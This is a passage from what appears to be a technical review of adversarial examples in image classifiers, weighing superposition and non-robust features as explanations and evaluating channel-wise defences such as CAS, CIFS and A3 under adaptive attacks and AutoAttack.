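| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes increases the overlap, but it also adds wrong answers for the attacker to aim at, so the table may exaggerate the effect of the overlap. Another experiment avoids this problem by keeping one class's direction at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then left the evidence for that class unchanged, as the formula predicts.

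Superposition could also explain why an attack computed on one network often works on another. Networks trained from different random starts arranged their classes differently when the inputs were independent, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence for neighbouring classes tended to appear together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

### Attacks on image classifiers

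Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers on four image sets, adding an extra layer just before the logits. Making this layer narrow forces the class directions to overlap. They again treated each class's weights as a feature, which meant they didn't need to discover the network's features but could test only the last step of the computation.

For each successful attack, they compared the predictions $w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$ across classes with gradient-based estimates of how much the perturbation changed each class's logit. They left out the original class and the wrong answer, since any successful attack has to lower the original class's logit relative to the wrong answer's. In one example, a perturbation that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the "horse" logit and raised the "ship" logit.

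The table gives results for the transformers trained on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 2/255. The overlap is the average absolute cosine similarity between the weights of two classes:

| Width of extra layer | Overlap between classes | Correlation with prediction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
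| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The more the classes overlapped, the better the prediction matched the attack. A ResNet-50, a convolutional network, showed the same trend on CIFAR-10, where the correlation between prediction and attack fell from 0.80 to 0.33 as overlap decreased. Its clean accuracy was at least 94.5% at every width, so low accuracy doesn't explain the trend. In transformers without an extra layer, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of directions they used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

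Some of the correlation follows from having so few dimensions. If ten classes were spread evenly around a circle, and an attack moved the activations in a random direction that favoured the wrong class over the original one, the correlation would average about 0.6. The measured 0.89 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The CIFAR-100 result is more convincing, because a similar calculation for 100 classes in 20 dimensions gives about 0.18, and the measured correlation was 0.61.

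Overlapping class weights may also not be superposition in the relevant sense. The weights for "cat" and "dog" may overlap because both logits depend on a channel that responds to fur. An attack that adds false evidence of fur would then raise both logits, even if every channel responded to only one kind of thing. Stevinson and colleagues did find that similar classes, such as cats and dogs, had similar directions.

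The last column of the table is the strongest evidence against the idea that overlap between classes causes the errors. Between the narrowest and widest layers, overlap fell by about 80%, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points, and as a share of clean accuracy it fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that reduced capacity alone doesn't explain the vulnerability, because accuracy on corrupted images did rise with clean accuracy. That conclusion is reasonable, but the figures also show that reducing overlap in the last layer did almost nothing to protect the network. Overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't test, could still be responsible.

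Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Shi and colleagues note that the study's evidence from deep networks consists of correlations with the overlap between classes. They also note that the study doesn't apply the formula to features recovered from intermediate layers.

### Robust networks and their features

Gorton and Lewis argue for a stronger conclusion, that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. For evidence from trained networks, they compared ResNet-18s that other researchers trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. They trained sparse autoencoders on each network's activations, allowing the same number of active entries for every network, and measured the reconstruction error. The error was lower for more robust networks.

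Gorton and Lewis reason that a layer with more superposition has more features to describe, so a fixed number of entries will describe it less accurately. However, a robust network's activations could also be easier to reconstruct because the network ignores fine textures that an ordinary network uses, even if its remaining features overlap as much as before. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of an alternative that would reduce the error without reducing superposition, but ignoring some features seems to be one if the number of dimensions in use falls in proportion to the number of features.

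They also counted how many autoencoder entries were active on clean and attacked images. In the last stage of the network, the average was 126 on clean images, 128 under FGSM and 351 under PGD. This fits the idea that a strong attack works by activating many features a little. But the autoencoder was trained on ordinary activations, so any unusual input might activate more entries. Counting the active entries on images with random noise of the same size as the attack would show whether the increase is specific to attacks.

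Even if both measurements track superposition accurately, they show only that training for robustness changes the features. To show that superposition causes errors in a trained network, researchers would need to change the superposition and measure the effect on robustness. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they have no way to do this outside toy models.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted how many features share the activity. If $p_i$ is the share of the total activation that belongs to entry $i$, the effective number of features is

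$$
F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)
$$

Four entries with equal shares count as 4 features. If one entry has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, the four count as only 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of channels gives the amount of superposition.

The superposition account predicts that adversarial training reduces the number of features. The number fell in small networks and on harder tasks, by up to 60% for ten-class classifiers, but on two-class tasks it as much as doubled. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones. When the researchers made the network a quarter as wide, the late layers no longer gained features.

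Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while one without it has to drop some. This may reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose networks had to distinguish 1,000 classes instead of ten. The extra features could also be arranged so that their overlaps do less harm, but $F$ can't detect this because it only counts features. $F$ also depends on how well the autoencoder finds the features, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it to compare networks rather than as the true number of features.

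Either way, having fewer features can't be the general reason why robust networks are robust. Shi and colleagues conclude from this work that overlapping directions can cause vulnerability in controlled examples, but that how often they do so in deep networks is still unresolved.

### Predictive patterns that break easily

The best-known rival explanation, which Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019, attributes adversarial errors to the data. Photographs contain patterns that predict their class well but that a tiny perturbation can change. For example, dog photographs might share a faint texture that people don't notice. Using that texture can improve the accuracy of a network trained only for accuracy. An attacker can then make the network misclassify a photograph of a cat by adding the texture to it, even though the texture is a real property of dogs.

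Gorton and Lewis describe the experiment that supports this explanation. Researchers perturb images towards wrong classes, label them with those classes and train a new network on these images. A perturbed image of a cat labelled "dog" still looks like a cat to a person, so all the labels seem wrong. Yet the new network classifies ordinary photographs correctly. The perturbations must therefore contain something that helps the network recognize real dogs.

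This is hard to explain if attacks work only through accidental overlaps. Suppose that in the first network, features for windows and wheels overlap with "dog", and the attack adds a little of both. A new network trained on those images would learn that windows and wheels indicate a dog, which wouldn't help it recognize real dogs. Gorton and Lewis reply that the attacks contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves. That reply would be more convincing if the two networks had similar overlaps. The high transfer rates in the synthetic task show that networks can develop similar overlaps when the data constrain the arrangement of features, but the relabelling result doesn't show that these two networks did.

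The synthetic task is harder for the rival account to explain. Every input value is real evidence for its class, so the inputs contain no misleading patterns, yet the attacks succeeded when the classes had to share dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as complementing other explanations. In their view, the same pattern can be robust if the network stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the answer, and fragile if it doesn't. Both accounts could therefore be true of one network, with some attacks using a faint dog texture and others using windows and wheels.

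### A network that may have little superposition

InceptionV1 is a difficult case for the claim that superposition is the main cause of adversarial errors. Cammarata now believes that its channels are mostly coherent and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the apparent exceptions. Yet Rathi and Yu's patching experiments showed that the network is easy to attack. If Cammarata is right, something else must make it vulnerable.

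His claim is disputed, and the autoencoder results in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* support the opposite view. InceptionV1 computes 1,000 class logits from 1,024 channels, so its class directions could all be at right angles, while a ResNet-18 computes them from 512 channels, so some of its class directions must overlap. If overlap between classes were a major cause of errors, InceptionV1 should be harder to fool at the same perturbation budget, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

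Cammarata's improved network would allow a closer comparison, since it matches InceptionV1 in size and training data but has a last layer that he found much easier to interpret. If superposition makes the original so vulnerable, the improved network should resist the same attacks better. If both fail equally, either superposition matters little or the improved network's channels still contain overlapping features despite being easier to interpret.

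### Are polysemantic channels more vulnerable?

The superposition account seems to suggest that polysemantic channels should be more vulnerable than others. If a channel responds to both cats and cars, an attacker can also use features of cars to change the evidence for cats. Stevinson and colleagues, Gorton and Lewis, and Bereska and colleagues all studied classes, autoencoder features or whole layers, and none compared polysemantic channels with others. Bereska and colleagues suggest that future work trace how specific features contribute to vulnerability.

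The prediction is also less certain than it seems. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a channel can be polysemantic even when the features are at right angles. In that case, adding car features doesn't change the reading for cats, although both affect the same channels.

A channel can also seem to respond to a single feature and still take part in superposition. In the layer with 101 features, each channel responds ten times more strongly to its own feature than to the target. The images that activate it most would show only its own feature, so a label based on them would look accurate. Yet the attack on the target uses all 100 channels.

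That example also shows why testing channels one at a time could miss this kind of attack. Each channel's activation changes by only 0.05, so none stands out as sensitive. Copying one attacked channel into a clean run raises the target's reading by 0.005, while copying all 100 raises it by 0.5. Results from real networks only partly match the example. Rathi and Yu found that the best channel to restore usually differed between photographs, as we might expect if no fixed set of channels is weak. But restoring that one channel recovered about a fifth of the correct class's lead, far more than it would if the damage were spread evenly over thousands of channels.

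Researchers could test this directly by grouping the top images of every channel in one layer of a convolutional network by which earlier channels caused the response, as *PURE* does. Channels whose groups have different causes would count as polysemantic. Researchers could then match these with other channels that have similar average activity and similar $|\gamma|\sum|w|/\sigma$, adapted to that layer's inputs. In the first layer, this quantity is the limit on how far an attack can move a channel after normalization. Copying the activations of equal-sized sets of each kind from attacked images into clean runs would show which kind does more damage. Repeating the test with random noise would help show whether interference between overlapping features is the cause. If it is, the polysemantic channels should do more damage than the others mainly under attack, because noise pushes the overlapping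 features in different directions and most of its effects cancel.

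## Repairing a network channel by channel

Repairing individual channels is a practical way to test whether they cause a network's errors. If they do, damping or retraining those channels should make the network more robust with little loss of clean accuracy. If an attack instead spreads small effects over many overlapping features, repairing selected channels should help less.

Xu and colleagues made a small repair to a trained network by masking ten channels. The methods below work during adversarial training, so they have to outperform plain adversarial training to show that the choice of channels matters.

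### Weighting channels by class

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) compared the channels that clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images activate late in a ResNet-18. In a normally trained network, attacked images produced larger activations that were spread more evenly across channels, including channels that clean images of the same class rarely activated. Adversarial training mostly removed the difference in size, but attacked images still activated many of those channels.

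Their method, CAS, adds a small classifier to a late layer. The classifier averages each feature map $f_k$ and learns a weight $M_{k,c}$ from every channel $k$ to every class $c$. The network then multiplies each map by its weight for one class:

$$
\tilde f_k=M_{k,c}\,f_k
$$

During training, $c$ is the correct class, and afterwards it is the class that the small classifier predicts. If a channel has an activation of 2 and weights of 1.5 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", the next layer receives 3 when the classifier predicts "cat" and 0.2 when it predicts "dog". Training minimizes the network's usual loss plus $\beta$ times the small classifier's loss, where $\beta$ is a constant.

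The multiplication matters, because adding the small classifier without it lowered accuracy under attack. But the multiplication also creates a new vulnerability, since an attack that makes the small classifier predict "dog" for a cat will strengthen the dog channels and weaken the cat channels.

### Damping channels that count against the answer

*CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines a channel's relevance to a class as the rate at which the class's logit rises with the channel's activation. In the layer just before the logits, this is the weight connecting the channel to the class's logit. When a channel with negative relevance becomes more active, the logit falls.

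In an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, clean images mostly activated channels with positive relevance to the correct class, while attacks amplified those with negative relevance. The attack's goal partly explains this, as in the ski resort example, so it is more informative that adversarial training didn't fully prevent the amplification. In the adversarially trained network, around 150 of the 512 channels had negative relevance and were still much more active on attacked images than on clean ones.

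CIFS estimates relevance separately for each image. A small classifier, which the researchers call a probe, first predicts logits $p_c$ from the layer. The method then calculates how the sum of the two largest logits would change if a small amount $\delta_k$ were added to every position of channel $k$, and turns the result into a multiplier $m_k$:

$$
g_k=\frac{\partial}{\partial\delta_k}\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{top 2}}p_c,\qquad
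m_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha g_k}}
$$

With $\alpha=10$, a channel with a relevance of 0.5 keeps 99% of its activation, and one with a relevance of −0.5 keeps less than 1%. Using two logits protects against a mistake by the probe. In an adversarially trained network under twenty-step PGD, the correct class had the largest logit for only 47% of images but was among the top two for 72%.

This multiplier raised accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 46.6% to 49.9%. A softmax over the relevances, which concentrates activity in the few most relevant channels, raised it to 51.2%. Yan and colleagues used the softmax version in their main tests.

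### Penalizing movement

Zhang and colleagues also used their sensitivity measure for repair. They ranked the channels of an ordinary VGG-16 and took the most sensitive 10% in each of the last six convolutional layers. They then fine-tuned those layers with an extra penalty:

$$
\text{loss}=\text{adversarial training loss}+\lambda\sum_{k\in\Omega}\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\big|a_{k,p}(x)-a_{k,p}(x')\big|
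$$

The penalty is the earlier sensitivity measure for one image, summed over the set $\Omega$ of chosen channels. A channel with activations 3 and 1 on the clean image and 5 and 0 on the attacked one adds (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 to the penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$.

A separate experiment shows why they stabilized these channels instead of removing them. Multiplying the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of channels by 0.7 made the ordinary network's accuracy on clean images collapse, while doing the same to other channels had little effect. The sensitive channels evidently carry much of the information the network needs on clean images.

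The three methods had the following results on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255:

| Method | Network | Clean accuracy, plain adversarial training | Clean accuracy, with repair | PGD accuracy, plain adversarial training | PGD accuracy, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | ResNet-18 | 84.3% | 86.8% | 46.5% | 48.9% |
| CIFS | ResNet-18 | 84.6% | 83.9% | 46.6% | 51.2% |
| Sensitivity penalty | VGG-16 | 85.1% | 86.0% | 37.4% | 39.6% |

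The attacks used twenty steps for CAS and CIFS and ten for the sensitivity penalty. None of the three repairs appears to lower clean accuracy much, and two raise it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the choice of channels mattered. Penalizing a random 10% of the channels gave 35.5% accuracy under PGD, worse than no penalty, and penalizing all of them gave 37.9%. This supports choosing channels by sensitivity, but the penalty's strength may also have differed between groups. With the same $\lambda$, penalizing every channel sums about ten times as many terms as penalizing 10% of them, while random channels contribute less than sensitive ones because they change less under perturbation. Tuning $\lambda$ separately for each group would make the comparison fairer.

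### An attack on the repair itself

Each of these results comes from the researchers who designed the method, and a defence can appear to work because the attack against it is weak. For example, after training, CAS switches abruptly from one set of weights to another when its small classifier's choice of class changes. Gradients don't capture this switch, so an attack that follows the gradient of the final loss may miss the easiest way to cause an error.

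Some of Bai and colleagues' results look suspicious for this reason. When they combined CAS with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the network was 65.2% accurate under the one-step FGSM attack but 67.2% accurate under a many-step attack. With the same budget, a many-step attack should do at least as much damage as a one-step attack, so the many-step attack probably failed to find errors that exist.

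An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Yan and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 with CAS in two layers, using 100-step PGD and varying how much the attack aimed at the final prediction and how much at the CAS classifiers:

| Target of the attack | Accuracy with CAS |
|---|---|
| Final prediction only | 88.2% |
| Final prediction and CAS classifiers equally | 56.0% |
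| CAS classifiers 100 times as much as the final prediction | 46.7% |
| CAS classifier in the first modified layer only | 43.2% |

The network's clean accuracy was 86.7%, so attacking only the final prediction did no harm. Attacking a single CAS classifier brought accuracy below the 44.7% of plain adversarial training. Bai and colleagues had also attacked the CAS classifier alone, with twenty-step PGD, and still measured a small gain, but they tested a network with CAS in only one layer.

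The same range of attacks reduced a network with CIFS to between 48.7% and 52.8%, so its gain survived this test.

### AutoAttack

Researchers have often overestimated defences in this way. According to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), many early defences relied on gradient masking, which hides useful gradients from an attack without removing the network's errors. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, and it became a standard check because it combines different attacks and the defence's designers don't need to tune it.

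*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes the four attacks that make up AutoAttack. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one aimed at any wrong answer and the other at particular wrong classes. The third, FAB, also targets particular classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients don't stop it. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network gets it right under every attack.

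Three groups have tested CAS with AutoAttack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and two of them also tested CIFS. The third group is Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, who used the original code and recommended settings for both methods:

| Tested by | Plain adversarial training | With CAS | With CIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
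| Bai and colleagues | 41.9% | 44.7% | not tested |
| Yan and colleagues | 44.0% | 42.7% | 46.2% |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | 44.3% | 43.4% | 43.7% |

Each method improved the network in its designers' tests but made it worse in the 2026 tests by Gonçalves and colleagues. The tests differed. Yan and colleagues, for instance, used only Auto-PGD and Square Attack, on 2,000 images. But Gonçalves and colleagues also repeated the comparison with two networks, three image sets and three kinds of adversarial training. In all 18 combinations, both CAS and CIFS scored below the network without them. The combinations share code and settings, so they aren't independent replications, but they make a general benefit hard to believe.

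The sensitivity penalty hasn't had a comparable test. Zhang and colleagues tried two attacks that need no gradients, and the penalty kept a lead of about two points over plain adversarial training. That makes gradient masking less likely, but passing one of those attacks, NAttack, is weak evidence, because Bai and colleagues reported 83.3% accuracy for CAS under NAttack, while AutoAttack reduced it to 44.7%.

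### When training stops

Part of the gain from CIFS comes simply from less overfitting. During adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks and then falls as the network overfits to the attacks it has seen. The plain ResNet-18 reached 50.6% under twenty-step PGD around the 75th of 120 passes through the training images, then dropped to 46.6%. With CIFS, accuracy stayed near its peak.

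The main comparison used the networks at the end of training. At their best points in training, the ResNet-18 with CIFS was 49.8% accurate under 100-step PGD, and the one with plain adversarial training was 49.5% accurate. In a wider network, plain adversarial training did better, with 54.2% against 52.0% for CIFS. Stopping plain training at the right time would therefore have given nearly all of the benefit. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that CIFS reduces overfitting, and suggest it does so by suppressing redundant channels. This is useful, but it doesn't show that those channels caused the network's errors.

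When Bai and colleagues tested CAS with AutoAttack, the gain was similarly smaller at the best checkpoint (0.8 points) than at the end of training (2.8 points).

### Learning which channels to damp

Later methods try to keep the useful part of a disturbed activation. A 2023 method separates robust features from non-robust ones and adjusts the non-robust ones instead of discarding them. In the tests by Gonçalves and colleagues, it reached 45.9% accuracy under AutoAttack on the ResNet-18, compared with 44.3% for plain adversarial training. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) argues that multiplying a whole channel by one factor is too coarse, and proposes scaling individual activations instead.

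Gonçalves and colleagues' own module, A3, learns to mark some of a layer's channels on each image. With $s_{\text{all}}$ as the total size of the layer's activations and $s_{\text{marked}}$ as the part in marked channels, it calculates

$$
r=\frac{\ln(1+s_{\text{marked}})}{\ln(1+s_{\text{all}})}
$$

The module then multiplies the marked channels by $1-r$ and the others by $r$. If the marked channels have 20 of a total of 100, $r$ is 0.66, so they keep 34% of their activation and the others keep 66%. During training, the module also produces an amplified version, with factors of $1+r$ and $2-r$. An extra loss term penalizes the network whenever the damped version does worse than the amplified one.

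A3 had the best AutoAttack result of the nine methods in the ResNet-18 comparison, including plain adversarial training. The researchers also changed what the module did after training:

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Twenty-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.0% | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| A3 | 84.4% | 58.7% | 47.3% |
| A3, switched off after training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 46.7% |
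| A3, marked channels set to zero | 85.0% | 51.0% | 46.6% |

Damping the channels seems to add 7.1 points under PGD over the same network with the module switched off, but it adds only 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the 3-point gain over plain adversarial training therefore comes from how A3 changes the network's weights during training, rather than from damping the marked channels afterwards.

The last row is the most direct test of whether the marked channels are the fragile ones. Setting them to zero doesn't lower clean accuracy compared with plain adversarial training, so the network hardly depends on them. But it doesn't improve accuracy under attack either, as it should if those channels were carrying the disturbance to the output. Accuracy under AutoAttack also barely changed, to 47.0%, when the module was placed after the first block instead of the fourth, although the channels in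 the first block detect much simpler patterns.

### Repair against corruptions

Noise and blur don't adapt to a defence, so a weak attacker can't explain a repair's success against them, but the repair still needs to be compared with a strong baseline. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training alone raised the VGG-16's accuracy under the most severe Gaussian noise from 39.9% to 79.5%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 91.1% to 85.1%. A channel-based repair compared only with an ordinary network could therefore show a large improvement and still be worse than adversarial training.

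Two recent papers report gains in robustness without selecting individual channels. *Suppress and Diversify* selects pathways through the network that produce robust features, then makes them more varied. It reports better accuracy on corrupted images across several benchmarks and tasks, and on other images that differ from the training data. *AR2* (2025) uses the network's attention to guide a two-stage repair. It outperformed three other methods, and repairing a network for one type of corruption rarely reduced its performance on others.

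Removing unstable concepts from concept bottleneck models is still the closest equivalent to removing fragile channels, and it brought only small gains on ImageNet.

### Choosing channels by what they mean

None of the methods for adversarial training uses a concept label. CAS and CIFS choose channels by their relation to the class scores, the sensitivity penalty by how far their activations move, and A3 by whatever lowers its training loss. CIFS damps a channel with a relevance of −0.5 in the same way whether the channel detects snow or nothing that a person could name. Even if the gains from CIFS had survived every attack, they would have been evidence for measuring relevance, not for interpreting channels. For the same reason, the poor AutoAttack results don't count against using concept labels.

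The sensitivity experiment already compares the chosen channels with random ones, so researchers could easily extend it to test labels. They could add a group of the same size, made up of the channels with the highest IoUs in each layer, adjust $\lambda$ so that every group starts with an equal penalty, and compare the networks at their best points under AutoAttack. As in the prediction tests, beating random channels wouldn't be enough, because stabilizing well-labelled channels would also have to help more than stabilizing equally sensitive channels with lower IoUs.
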